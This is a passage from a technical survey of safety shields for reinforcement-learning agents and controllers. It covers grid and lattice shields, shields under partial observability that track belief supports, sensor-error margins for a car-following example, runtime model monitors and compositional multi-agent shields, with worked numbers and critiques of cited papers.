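*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) turns the sampling method into a tool for models written in Uppaal, a program for modelling and checking timed systems. The tool also shrinks the finished table by merging neighbouring cells, which often allow the same actions, into larger boxes. It extends a box one interval at a time, as long as all the box's cells allow the same actions and the box does not overlap a finished one. It also avoids cutting any other region into a shape that is no longer a box. A decision tree then stores the boxes and allows the same actions as the grid in every state.

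| System | Cells | Boxes after merging | Time to compute shield | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk against the clock | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

Merging also works on a grid in transformed coordinates. With energy and velocity as the variables, the grid for the ball needed 1,300 cells, which the algorithm merged into 79 boxes.

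The tool is more automatic than the 2023 method but more prone to error. It draws random outcomes from their distribution instead of spacing them evenly, so it can miss a rare one. The user can make this less likely by having the tool repeat each simulation, and Brorholt and colleagues used 20 repetitions for the converter. The user can also leave variables out of the grid to reduce the number of cells. The tool then fixes those variables at their initial values, which makes the shield unsafe if they affect safety and have other values when the agent chooses an action.

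A third setting determines whether leaving the range of the grid counts as safe. If it counts as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting the ball when it is moving very fast. If it counts as safe, the shield allows more actions, but the tool doesn't check whether the system could return to the grid in a dangerous state.

### A lattice with a stated confidence

The sampling method needs a simulator, but Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, use recorded transitions instead. They assume that the system is a linear Markov decision process. In such a process, the probability of moving into any given set of states is a weighted sum of $d$ functions of the state and action, called features. The designer knows the features but not the weights. The probability of staying safe after an action is then also a weighted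 sum of the features, so a program can estimate it by regression.

The aim is to find a probabilistic controlled invariant set. From every state in such a set, some policy keeps the system inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The program computes these probabilities backwards from the last step, but only at the points of a lattice with spacing $\delta$. A function called a quantizer assigns each state to its nearest lattice point, which differs from it by at most $\delta$ in each variable. At lattice point $x$ and step $j$, the program uses a cautious estimate of the probability of staying safe after action $u$:

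$$\hat\theta_j^{\top}\phi(x,u) \;-\; \beta_j\,\sigma_j(x,u) \;-\; d L \delta.$$

The first term is the regression estimate, with features $\phi$ and estimated weights $\hat\theta_j$. The second allows for limited data and is largest for states and actions unlike those recorded. The third, in which $L$ is the fastest rate at which any feature can change, covers the states between lattice points. Subtracting it makes the estimate valid for every state assigned to the lattice point, whereas sampling a few points of a cell would not. An action is safe if the result is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

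For a set chosen in advance, with probability at least $\eta$ (the confidence level), the program keeps only states from which the system can stay in the set for $N$ steps with probability $1-\varepsilon$. This guarantee may not hold if the program uses the same data to find the set and to check it, because the search may favour a set that looks safe by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore check the candidate set with fresh data that neither the search nor the learning agent has used. They write their shielding algorithm for $N = 1$, where each step may leave the set with probability $\varepsilon$, so small risks can add up over a long run.

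The shield was tested on a version of MountainCar, in which a weak car must swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to climb out. The grid had 200 positions and 30 speeds. With both learning algorithms tested, the car stayed within its limits throughout training in 9 of 30 runs without the shield and in all 30 with it. The shield raised the number of runs that reached the goal from 23 to 28 with a deep Q-network. With SARSA, a related algorithm, the number fell from 23 to 20, probably because the shield blocked some of the hard swings the car needed.

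These results do not confirm the confidence level. Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the size of the second term separately from the confidence levels in the theory. The third term is a bigger problem. With the 108 features in the test, it stays below 0.05 only if $L\delta$ is below about 0.0005, but some features change far more than that between neighbouring lattice points. A much finer lattice would satisfy the theorem but would need many more points. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest using a fine lattice only near the boundary of the safe set and where the features change quickly.

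## What the shield must be able to observe

So far, the shield has worked from the exact state. In practice it has only sensor readings and its own records, and many states may produce the same readings.

### Actions that are safe in every possible state

Let $S(o)$ be the set of states that could produce the observation $o$. The shield computes its answer from $o$ alone, so it gives the same answer in all of these states. It may therefore allow an action only if that action is safe in every one of them:

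$$\sigma_{obs}(o) \subseteq \bigcap_{s \in S(o)} \sigma(s).$$

Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors with a pit behind one of them, and its sensors give the same readings whichever door the pit is behind. Each of the two possible states has a safe action, but no action is safe in both, so the shield cannot find an action that is guaranteed to be safe.

The shield should have stopped the robot in the corridor before the doors, where it could still turn back. Walking on would be safe if the sensors could locate the pit, since one door is always safe, but the readings are identical wherever the pit is, so the shield cannot pick the right door. The designer therefore has to solve the game over sets of possible states. Computing the safe actions for each exact state and keeping those that all the possible states share would still allow the robot to walk on. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning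 via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) define a shield as a function from the set of possible states to the allowed actions. It allows an action only if the agent can still stay safe from the new set of possible states, whatever it observes next. As in the game over exact states, probabilities make no difference.

An extra sensor that detects the pit would solve the robot's problem. A sign that the robot passed earlier might also solve it, if the shield uses past observations to rule out states, as in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025).

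However, a shield does not need to observe a variable if the same actions are safe whatever its value.

### What the car has to measure

Prebet and colleagues' neural network receives the positions and speeds of the cars. Their safety proof also uses the accelerations of both cars, the current time, and the time of the rear car's last decision. The invariant must include these variables because it holds at every moment, even halfway through a control period.

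To remove them, Prebet and colleagues first require the network's choice to be safe for all their possible values:

$$\forall a_r, a_r^+, a_f, t, t_e, t_e^+ \; \big(\text{inv} \rightarrow \text{mon}\big).$$

Here $a_r$ and $a_f$ are the accelerations of the rear and front cars, $t$ is the time, $t_e$ is the time of the last decision, and a plus sign marks a value after the new decision. The formula inv is the invariant, and mon checks that the proved controller could have made the same choice. Like the intersection above, the quantifier "for all" covers every combination of hidden values that the invariant permits.

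A shield cannot evaluate this formula directly because nobody measures the quantified variables. Prebet and colleagues therefore simplify it under explicit assumptions about the software and the situation:

- The software around the network turns each action into the specified acceleration.
- It records the time of each decision, and decisions are at most $T$ seconds apart.
- The controlled car is behind the other one, and their centres are at least one car length apart.
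- The constants lie in their stated ranges.

The simplified invariant contains only positions and speeds. It requires that both speeds lie between zero and the speed limit, that the cars have not collided, and that full braking would still prevent a collision. The check on the network's choice becomes the familiar conditions for braking, idling and accelerating. KeYmaera X verified that the short and long versions are equivalent under these assumptions, so they block exactly the same actions.

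Each hidden variable drops out for a different reason:

| Variable | Can the shield read it? | What the condition uses |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of both cars | Yes | The measured gap |
| Speeds of both cars | Yes | The measured speeds |
| Front car's acceleration | No | The hardest braking, $B$, from now on |
| Rear car's actual braking | No | The guaranteed braking, $b$ |
| Time until the next decision | No | The longest possible time, $T$ |

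Measuring the front car's acceleration would not help the shield. In the model, a front car that is speeding up now can brake at 8 m/s² a moment later, so its current acceleration does not affect which actions are safe. Its speed is worth measuring because speed cannot change instantly.

The shield also needs the constants, including the length of the cars. A later section covers what it can do when some constants are unknown. By default, the simulator highway-env reports only whether a vehicle is present, its position and its speed, according to Farama Foundation's *Observations*. Farama Foundation also documents that the simulator's cars are 5 metres long by default, so the shield can treat the length as fixed. Behind a 15-metre truck, the centres would be 10 metres apart at contact rather than 5, and the shield's thresholds would be 5 metres too low.

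### What a missing or inexact reading costs

If a reading has a known maximum error, the shield has to allow for every true value within that error. For the car this takes only one test. A smaller gap and a slower front car both make the situation more dangerous, so the worst possible state combines the smallest possible gap with the lowest possible front speed. Let $\hat g$ and $\hat v_f$ be the measured gap and front speed, with errors of at most $\varepsilon_g$ and $\varepsilon_v$. With the illustrative constants, an acceleration $a$ between −5 and 5 m/s² is safe if

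$$\hat g - \varepsilon_g > 5 + \frac{v_r^2}{10} - \frac{(\hat v_f - \varepsilon_v)^2}{16} + \left(1 + \frac{a}{5}\right)\left(v_r + \frac{a}{2}\right).$$

Suppose both cars appear to travel at 20 m/s, and the errors are at most 1 metre and 1 m/s. The front car may be travelling at only 19 m/s, which shortens its stopping distance from 25 to 22.6 metres. Together with the metre of uncertainty in the gap, this raises every threshold by about 3.4 metres. If the shield cannot measure the front car's speed at all, it has to assume that the car is standing still:

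| What the shield can read | Brake | Idle | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap and both speeds, exactly | 20 m | 40 m | 65 m |
| Gap to within 1 m, front speed to within 1 m/s | 23.4 m | 43.4 m | 68.4 m |
| Gap and own speed only | 45 m | 65 m | 90 m |
| Gap only, with a top speed of 40 m/s | 165 m | 205 m | 250 m |

Even a fairly rough measurement of the front car's speed therefore saves more than 20 metres.

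The last row resembles a rule that Bombarda and colleagues call "Go super safe". The rule brakes whenever the gap is smaller than the RSS distance for a car at top speed behind a stationary one, so it doesn't require observing either car's speed. With the illustrative constants, that distance is 245 metres between bumpers, or 250 between centres. Their simulated car can detect others only up to 200 metres ahead, so with these constants it would brake for every car it detected.

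The car's own speed matters more than the front car's. If the car were really travelling at 21 m/s instead of 20, the exact thresholds would rise by 4.1 metres for braking, 5.1 for idling and 6.1 for accelerating.

A software setting can cause much larger errors. Highway-env scales each value to a range and, by default, clips anything outside it. One example configuration in Farama Foundation's documentation sets the range for speeds to −20 to 20 m/s, so the car's own speed reads 20 m/s whether it is driving at 20 or 30. At 30 m/s the car needs 90 metres to stop, but a shield that used the reading would calculate 40. To be safe, the shield would have to treat a reading of 20 as the car's top speed.

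All these margins depend on a strict limit on the error. A neural network that detects cars in camera images usually has no such limit, so *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) offers a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

### Why braking stays safe when a reading cannot confirm it

If the measured gap is below the braking threshold of 23.4 metres, the shield cannot confirm that full braking will prevent a collision. This can happen even when every earlier decision was correct.

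Suppose the measured gap is 43.5 metres and both cars appear to travel at 20 m/s, so the shield allows idling. In the worst case, the true gap is 42.5 metres and the front car is travelling at 19 m/s. If the front car then brakes as hard as it can, one second later the true gap is 37.5 metres and the front car has slowed to 11 m/s. Full braking requires just under 37.5 metres, so it is still safe. But the sensors may report a gap of 36.5 metres and a front speed of 10 m/s. With the same errors, the shield has to allow for a gap of 35.5 metres and a front speed of 9 m/s, and full braking would then need almost 40 metres.

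The car is still safe if it brakes. The shield allowed idling only because full braking one second later would be safe from every state the car could then be in, including its true state. After the car brakes, full braking remains safe at the next decision. The shield should therefore always allow braking and apply the margins only to idling and accelerating. It only has to check that full braking is safe once, at the start of the journey, when the car may be standing still with plenty of room.

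A shield that switched itself off whenever a reading lay outside the safe region would stop protecting the agent when it most needed protection. One of the shields built by Prebet and colleagues checks actions only while the observed state satisfies the invariant, which includes limits on the speeds. The simulator occasionally produced speeds outside those limits, which would have deactivated the shield, so they changed the limits in the check.

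### How far the sensors must reach

When the sensors show an empty road, a stopped car may be just beyond their range, so the shield has to treat the edge of the range as if such a car were there.

At 40 m/s (144 km/h), the car needs 160 metres to stop. If it idles, it travels another 40 metres before it can brake, and the length of the cars adds 5 metres. Idling therefore requires 205 metres. The simulated car can see 200 metres, so the shield may allow only braking even when the road looks empty. With a control period of half a second, idling would require 185 metres and would be safe.

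The range of the sensors thus sets a speed limit for each action. With the original control period of one second, these are the highest speeds at which an action is safe on a road that looks empty:

| Sensor range | Accelerate | Idle | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 12.4 m/s | 16.8 m/s | 21.2 m/s |
| 100 m | 21.6 m/s | 26.2 m/s | 30.8 m/s |
| 200 m | 34.7 m/s | 39.4 m/s | 44.2 m/s |

Bombarda and colleagues acknowledge that the required distance may exceed the visible distance. Yet their shield, which they call an enforcer, is inactive when it observes no car in front, because they consider it unnecessary then. For a car holding its speed at 40 m/s, this is justified only if every car beyond the visible range is moving at about 9 m/s or faster, since it would then travel at least 5 metres while braking, enough to cover the difference between the two distances. This assumption may be reasonable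 in a simulator where traffic keeps moving, but stationary cars at the back of a traffic jam would violate it.

A limit on the number of observed cars can be worse than a short range. The simulated car observes only the four closest vehicles ahead across all lanes. If all four are in other lanes, a car in its own lane can be missing from the observation even when it is much closer than 200 metres. Bombarda and colleagues traced the only crash in their tests with the enforcer to this limit. The car first observed the vehicle ahead in its own lane while overtaking another one, too late to react. They saw no further crashes when the car made two decisions per second instead of one, but this only shortened the delay before it could react and did not remove the observation limit.

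A shield could handle the limit by checking how many places in the list are taken. Highway-env sets unused places to zero and marks them as empty, so an empty place means the simulator found no more cars within its fixed perception distance, which appears in the source code published by Farama Foundation. If all four places are taken, an unlisted car can be anywhere beyond the fourth car. The shield should then treat the distance to the fourth car as its sensor range.

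By default, the simulator also hides vehicles behind the car. A shield based on RSS does not need to observe them, but one that uses the mirror-image condition of Prebet and colleagues does.

### Cars hidden behind other objects

In town, buildings and large vehicles often block the view well within sensor range. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions involving driverless Waymo cars whose view was blocked in this way. In one, a city bus in San Francisco had hidden the other car, and in another, a delivery truck had hidden a cyclist.

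In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) place an imaginary vehicle at each relevant edge of the visible area. It may be anywhere along that edge, with any direction and speed within set limits. The top speed could be 110 percent of the speed limit, for example, to allow for ordinary speeding. A program then computes everywhere the vehicle could go. As in the city-driving shield of Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, the self-driving car may follow a trajectory only if a safe emergency manoeuvre remains available.

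To keep the car from stopping at every corner, Orzechowski and colleagues leave out edges of the visible area that cannot matter, such as those on lanes that never meet the car's route or that have to give way to it. They also leave out edges where traffic drives out of view, such as the far end of the car's own lane, because a vehicle beyond that edge will not come back. But the car can still run into that vehicle from behind, so it has to be able to stop within the area it can see.

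*RADIUS* (2023) states its requirement as a minimum sensor range. If planning takes $t_{plan}$ seconds and the plan covers $t_f$ seconds, the car has to detect every obstacle within

$$(t_f + t_{plan})(v_{ego} + v_{obs}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{L^2 + W^2},$$

where $v_{ego}$ and $v_{obs}$ are the top speeds of the car and the obstacles, and $L$ and $W$ are the car's length and width. The speeds are added because an obstacle may be coming towards the car. For a total of three seconds and top speeds of 40 m/s, a car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide needs a range of about 243 metres. On a one-way road, the formula is stricter than necessary for oncoming traffic that does not exist.

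The view can also shrink suddenly, for example at the crest of a hill. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its sensors detect 80 metres of empty road. Idling is safe if any stationary car is at least 65 metres ahead, so the shield allows it. One second later, the sensors cover only 40 metres. Full braking requires 45 metres to a stationary car, so a shield that used only the current view would find no safe action. But the car has driven only 20 of the 80 metres it observed, so the next 60 are still clear if nobody can enter from the side, and braking is safe for the same reason as with the noisy reading.

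A shield can avoid some of this hard braking if the planner takes hidden vehicles into account. Nyberg and colleagues' planner plans mainly for the likely case, in which no hidden vehicle appears, but keeps a fallback ready for the worst case. It also considers what the car will be able to see later. If nothing comes into view as the car approaches a junction, the planner can rule out some of the places where a vehicle could have been hidden.

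### Checking the model with inexact sensors and actuators

Safety margins work only if the errors and the motion stay within the limits assumed in the proof. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, derive monitors that check this while the system runs. A monitor tests whether the model $\alpha$ could have led from one reading to the next. The monitors use the dL formula $\langle\alpha\rangle P$, which means that $P$ is true after at least one run of $\alpha$, whereas $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ is true after every run.

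Actuators, such as engines and brakes, may not deliver exactly the control the software chose, for instance when the wheels slip. Mitsch and Platzer let the actual control differ from the chosen one by up to a limit $\Delta$. The monitor cannot measure the actual control, so it checks whether some value within that limit could have produced the observed motion. Suppose the car chooses to accelerate at 2 m/s² from 20 m/s, and $\Delta$ is 0.5 m/s². After one second, a speed between 21.5 and 22.5 m/s is consistent with the model, while 22.8 m/s triggers an alarm. If the invariant held before and the check passes, the invariant still holds. As with any action that covers a range of accelerations, the gap must be large enough for the highest one, here 2.5 m/s².

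Inexact sensors are harder to deal with because the monitor does not have the true values at either end of the step. Let $y$ be a true value and $\hat y$ its measurement, with an error of at most $\Delta$. Mitsch and Platzer combine a proof made in advance with a check at run time. The proof shows that the controller preserves the invariant $J$ for every possible true value around the measurement:

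$$\big(\forall y \in [\hat y - \Delta, \hat y + \Delta]\; J\big) \;\rightarrow\; [\alpha]\,\big(\forall y \in [\hat y - \Delta, \hat y + \Delta]\; J\big).$$

At run time, the monitor reads only measurements. It checks whether at least one possible true value around the old measurement could have led to the new one under the model. If so, the proof shows that every value around the new measurement satisfies $J$, even if the value that passed the check was not the real one. The real value is among these as long as the sensor's error is at most $\Delta$, so under that condition the guarantee applies to the true state.

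This requirement is stricter than the earlier argument for braking, because each new measurement has to be enough on its own to show that the car is safe. The reading of 36.5 metres and 10 m/s would not be enough, even though the car was safe. A controller that meets the requirement has to keep a larger distance.

A monitor that compares only two measurements at a time can also miss a slow drift. After $n$ steps, the true value may differ from the model's prediction by up to $2\Delta(n+1)$. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of an aircraft avoiding another that flies at a constant speed of 0.5, measured with an error of up to 0.1. Two correct measurements of that speed can differ by 0.2, so the monitor accepts any change up to that size. After ten steps the bound is 2.2, more than four times the speed.

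Their second monitor updates a range of possible true values after each measurement. If the first measurement is 0.42, the true speed lies between 0.32 and 0.52. A second measurement of 0.55 allows values between 0.45 and 0.65, so together they leave 0.45 to 0.52. If the third measurement is 0.64, the true speed would have to be at least 0.54, which is outside that range. The monitor raises an alarm, although the last two measurements differ by only 0.09. It needs to store only the two ends of the range, not all past measurements.

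Mitsch and Platzer tested monitors in simulations of aircraft, a water tank and a train. When the sensors were exact, the monitors classified every step correctly. With random sensor errors, the aircraft monitor accepted no step that violated the model, but it raised false alarms in 19 percent of the steps that agreed with the model. For the water tank, 6 percent of the steps the monitor accepted were violations. A monitor cannot reliably detect a violation smaller than the sensor error.

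Two further theorems cover what happens after an alarm. In the ordinary case for a post-shield, the controller has chosen an unsafe action but the car has not yet carried it out. The fallback can then replace that action, and the invariant holds throughout the following motion.

The guarantee is weaker if the motion itself has departed from the model. The theorem shows that the fallback would have preserved the invariant if it had started when the violation began and the motion had followed the model from then on. In reality, the monitor detects the violation only afterwards. Suppose the front car brakes from 20 m/s at 10 m/s², although the model allows at most 8 m/s², so it stops after 20 metres instead of 25. If the rear car is also travelling at 20 m/s, 22 metres behind, and its brakes deliver only the guaranteed 5 m/s², it will crash even if it brakes at the same instant. From 30 metres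 behind, it would stop in time if it reacted within a quarter of a second.

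## Shields that track hidden state from past observations

When one reading leaves several states possible, earlier readings and actions can often rule some of them out. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which extends a Markov decision process with a set of observations and a probability $O(z \mid s)$ of observing $z$ in state $s$. If all the probabilities are known, a program can use Bayes' rule to compute a belief, which assigns a probability to each state given the agent's past observations and actions. A shield for absolute safety needs only the belief support, the set of states with nonzero probability.

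### Updating the belief support

After action $a$ and observation $z$, a support $B$ becomes

$$B' = \{\, s' : P(s,a,s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } O(z \mid s') > 0 \,\}.$$

The program collects every state the action can lead to from at least one state in $B$, then drops those that could not have produced the new observation.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of eight cells. There is a lamp in cell 4, a charging dock in cell 7 and a pit in cell 8. The robot's sensor recognises these three and reads "dark" everywhere else. Moving left takes the robot back exactly one cell (in cell 1 it stays put). Moving right takes it forward one or two cells because the floor is slippery. The robot starts in cell 1 and moves right three times:

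| Move | Possible cells after the move | Reading | New support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | Dark | {2, 3} |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | Dark | {3, 5} |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Dark | {5, 6} |

The support changes with each move even though the reading stays the same. A fourth move right would be unsafe, because from cell 6 the robot could slide into the pit. Moving left takes it to cell 4 or 5, and the next reading shows which. From cell 5 it can safely try to reach the dock. A shield without memory would have to treat every dark reading as possibly cell 6, so it would never allow a move right, and the robot could not leave cell 1.

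The same update works for the car behind, with ranges of values instead of lists of cells. Suppose the car measures the gap and its own speed exactly but not the speed of the front car. With a single reading, the shield has to allow for the front car standing still, so idling at 20 m/s requires a gap of more than 65 metres. The gap is 66 metres, so the car may idle, and it does. One second later the gap is 60 metres, so the front car has covered 14 metres. Since the front car cannot brake harder than 8 m/s², it must still be travelling at 10 m/s or more, and it needs at least 6.25 metres to stop. Idling now requires a gap of more than 58.75 metres, so the shield can allow the car to idle again. Without the earlier reading, the shield would still require more than 65 metres and would make the car brake.

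### Computing a shield over supports

Shields for POMDPs often enforce a reach-avoid task, in which the agent must never enter a bad state and must reach a goal with probability 1. A support is winning if a single policy that depends only on actions and observations meets both requirements from every state in the support.

In principle, a program can find the winning supports by running the backward algorithm for finite models, treating each support as one state. A support is unsafe if it contains a bad state. The program also removes supports that have no path to the goal through the remaining supports, and it repeats both steps until nothing changes. The shield then allows only actions certain to lead to a winning support.

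The requirement to reach the goal keeps the agent out of dead ends, such as a harmless side room with no way back. But the shield cannot make the agent head for the goal. A robot could move back and forth near the lamp forever, staying safe but never charging. Carr and colleagues therefore assume a fair policy, which keeps trying every allowed action in any situation that keeps recurring. A policy that gives each allowed action a fixed positive probability is fair. In the corridor, a robot with a fair policy may land in cell 6 and have to step back many times, but it will reach the dock with probability 1, although the guarantee does not limit the number of steps.

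### What the model has to contain

As with exact states, whether a support is winning depends on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. If the robot slid two cells in 1 percent of moves instead of half, it would need more attempts to reach the dock, but the same supports would be winning. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, use this fact to replace the infinitely many beliefs with a finite number of supports.

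Mistakes about what is possible do matter. Suppose the floor is actually dry, so the robot always moves one cell, while the model still allows for two. The shield keeps the robot out of the pit. But from cell 5 the robot always lands in cell 6, where the shield forbids moving right, so it never reaches the dock. Carr and colleagues prove the general rule: extra transitions in the model do not affect the guarantee of avoiding bad states, but the guarantee of reaching the goal requires exactly the right transitions. (The sentence that introduces their theorem on avoidance has the condition the wrong way round, but their formal definition is correct.)

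A missing transition can again make the shield allow an unsafe action. If the model assumes a dry floor and the real floor is slippery, the robot may move right from cell 6 and slide into the pit. Sometimes the update exposes such a mistake by leaving no possible state. For example, a robot that slips on its first move may reach the lamp after two moves, when the model predicts three. But the robot may also fall into the pit before any observation reveals the error. The model must also list every possible observation, or the update may discard the robot's true position.

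### The number of supports

If $n$ states produce the same observation, they form $2^n - 1$ supports. The corridor has five dark cells and so 31 dark supports. With 40 dark cells there would be more than a trillion. In the tests of Junges and colleagues, the number of supports depended much more on how many states looked alike than on how many states there were:

| Grid world | States | Observations | Supports | Time to compute shield |
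|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evade, 6 × 6 | 4,232 | 2,202 | $1.1 \times 10^{8}$ | 142 s |
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 4 | $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 65 | 4 | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | 30 s |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 816 | 74 | $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 753 s |

These times are short because the program uses a solver for logical formulas to look for simple policies, which choose an action from the current observation alone, instead of going through the supports one by one. Each policy it finds proves that certain supports are winning. The program then treats "follow this policy" as a new action that leads straight to the goal from those supports, and searches again. Every subset of a winning support is also winning, so the program stores only the largest winning supports.

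This search can miss winning supports. In the corridor, the robot has to move right from cell 5 and left from cell 6, although both are dark. No policy based only on the current reading can do both, so the designer would have to add memory to the model, which multiplies the number of states. A standard model checker run on the full set of supports would miss nothing, but it finished only 3 of the 12 test cases within 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory. Junges and colleagues report that their faster search missed nothing on these benchmarks.

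### Training with a support-based shield

Carr and colleagues combined these shields with deep reinforcement learning in six grid worlds with 37 to 5,976 states. In Obstacle, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. In Refuel, a rover must not run out of energy. The agent has to keep away from other robots in Avoid and Evade, catch one in Intercept, and collect valuable rocks but leave dangerous ones in Rocks. The shield worked as an action mask for five learning algorithms, including deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimisation.

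Carr and colleagues report violations for REINFORCE, an algorithm that updates its policy after complete episodes. The figures are averages over the six worlds, with 5,000 training episodes and at most one violation per episode:

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
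| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shield also made learning faster. In Obstacle, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the goal after about 47 steps with it. Rewards in these worlds are rare, so an agent that survives longer has more chances to find one.

Part of this benefit might come from the tracking alone, so Carr and colleagues also gave unshielded agents the current support as an extra input. This helped them learn but did not keep them safe, because the support describes where the agent may be, not what its next action could cause. One such agent in Obstacle moved south because that was a good move from some of its possible cells, although it risked a crash from others. It hit an obstacle two steps later. Even an unshielded agent that received the observation, the support and the shield's list of allowed actions did much worse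 than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

The shield did not always help. In Evade, it seldom blocked anything, and the actions it did block would rarely have led to a collision, so rewards hardly changed. In Refuel, the shield sent the rover back to recharge whenever bad luck could have stranded it. In very short episodes, an unshielded rover that took the risk earned more reward.

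### Removing the shield after training

A designer may want to remove a shield that is too strict. Carr and colleagues tried this after 1,000 episodes. When they removed the shield all at once, the agent violated the specification in almost half of the remaining 4,000 episodes, because it had never learned which actions the shield had been blocking. When they instead slowly lowered the probability that the shield was active from 1 to 0, the agent occasionally experienced the penalty for an unsafe action and learned to avoid such actions.

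Agents trained in this way had 27 violations during training and 5 afterwards, although the paper's abstract describes them as remaining safe. Gradually removing the shield suits tasks where a violation is a nuisance, which is also the use that Carr and colleagues suggest, but a car would have to keep its shield.

### Splitting a shield into parts

*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* reduces the number of supports by dividing the states into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computing a sub-shield for each. A part also includes the states just across its border, which are modeled as states the agent never leaves. Each sub-shield tracks only the possible states in its own part. If the designer split the corridor between cells 4 and 5, a support of {3, 5} would become {3} for one sub-shield and {5} for the other. The agent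 may take an action only if every sub-shield allows it.

A part with $n$ states has fewer than $2^n$ supports. For a 20 × 20 version of Obstacle, splitting the model lowers the bound on the number of supports from $2^{401}$ to $2^{145}$ per part. The program can also compute the sub-shields in parallel.

| Grid world | States | Time for one shield | Time for sub-shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
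| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | More than 100,000 s | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | More than 100,000 s | 860 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | More than 100,000 s | 4,601 s |

The paper claims to handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods, but where it gives both sizes, the largest environment solved with sub-shields has only 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest solved with a single shield. The claim might hold for the number of supports, which grows much faster than the number of states.

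Agents with sub-shields had no violations. During training they succeeded in 75 percent of runs, compared with 90 percent for agents with a single shield and 25 percent for unshielded ones. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95 percent of runs. The unshielded violation counts are identical to those in the 2023 paper, even though that paper averaged over six worlds and this one uses four.

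The paper proves that no action allowed by all the sub-shields leads to a bad state. Every state the agent could enter belongs to some part, and that part's sub-shield blocks the action if the state is bad. The paper also describes a procedure for reaching the goal but proves no theorem about it. If a part doesn't contain the goal, the procedure uses the part's exits towards the goal as substitute goals.

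The theorem also does not guarantee that an allowed action always exists. In the earlier example of a robot facing two doors with a pit behind one of them, the theorem's conditions permit the designer to put all states with the pit on the left in one part and all states with the pit on the right in the other. Each part has a safe door, so both sub-shields let the robot walk up to the doors. There, one sub-shield allows only the right door and the other only the left, which leaves the robot with no allowed action, whereas a single shield would have stopped it earlier.

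An older method, from *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* by Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), avoids this problem. It allows an action only if each support that may result lies entirely in the winning region of one part. They start with the part that contains the goal and work backwards, using the winning border states of one part as goals for its neighbours. They prove that the agent can then both avoid the bad states and reach the goal. However, the resulting shield can be stricter than a single shield. In one of their examples, the only safe route from a cell leads through the neighbouring room and back, so the separate calculations reject the cell even though a single shield accepts it.

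Their shields guided a planner, which simulates possible futures before each action. The method handled a model with 1.2 million states, for which computing a single shield had not finished after an hour. But the planner estimates the support from samples, so it can miss a rare state, and the guarantee depends on having enough samples.

### When no action is left

If one shield covers the whole model, an agent that starts in a winning support always has an allowed action, but there may be no winning support. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tested the shield of Carr and colleagues on an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centreline. The software often misjudged the aircraft's position, and no support was winning, so the shield blocked almost every run at the first step. In a version of Obstacle with noisy readings, 98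 to 99 percent of runs got stuck. The shield worked well for balancing a pole on a cart, where a reading nearly identifies the state.

A shield that tracks only the support, the set of states consistent with past observations, treats a state with probability 0.0001 the same as one with probability 0.49. If almost any reading can occur in almost any state, readings rule out few states, and soon no action is safe in all those that remain. Shields that use estimated error rates can allow more actions in such cases, but they give up the absolute guarantee of safety.

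With several agents, each one also has to allow for what the others might do. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gave each agent its own shield, which tracks the possible situations without any communication. The agents moved at random among the allowed actions on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles:

| Agents | Range of vision | Runs in which a shield had no safe action | Runs in which all reached their targets |
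|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 cells | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 2.2% | 53.3% |

No agents collided in any of these runs. A stricter shield never ran out of actions, but it mostly kept the agents in place, and at most 5.5 percent of its runs succeeded.

The car behind avoids this problem because its fallback, full braking, works throughout the safe region. Any support inside the region therefore has a safe action, and the designer doesn't need to search over supports.

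## Shields that read the state through learned perception

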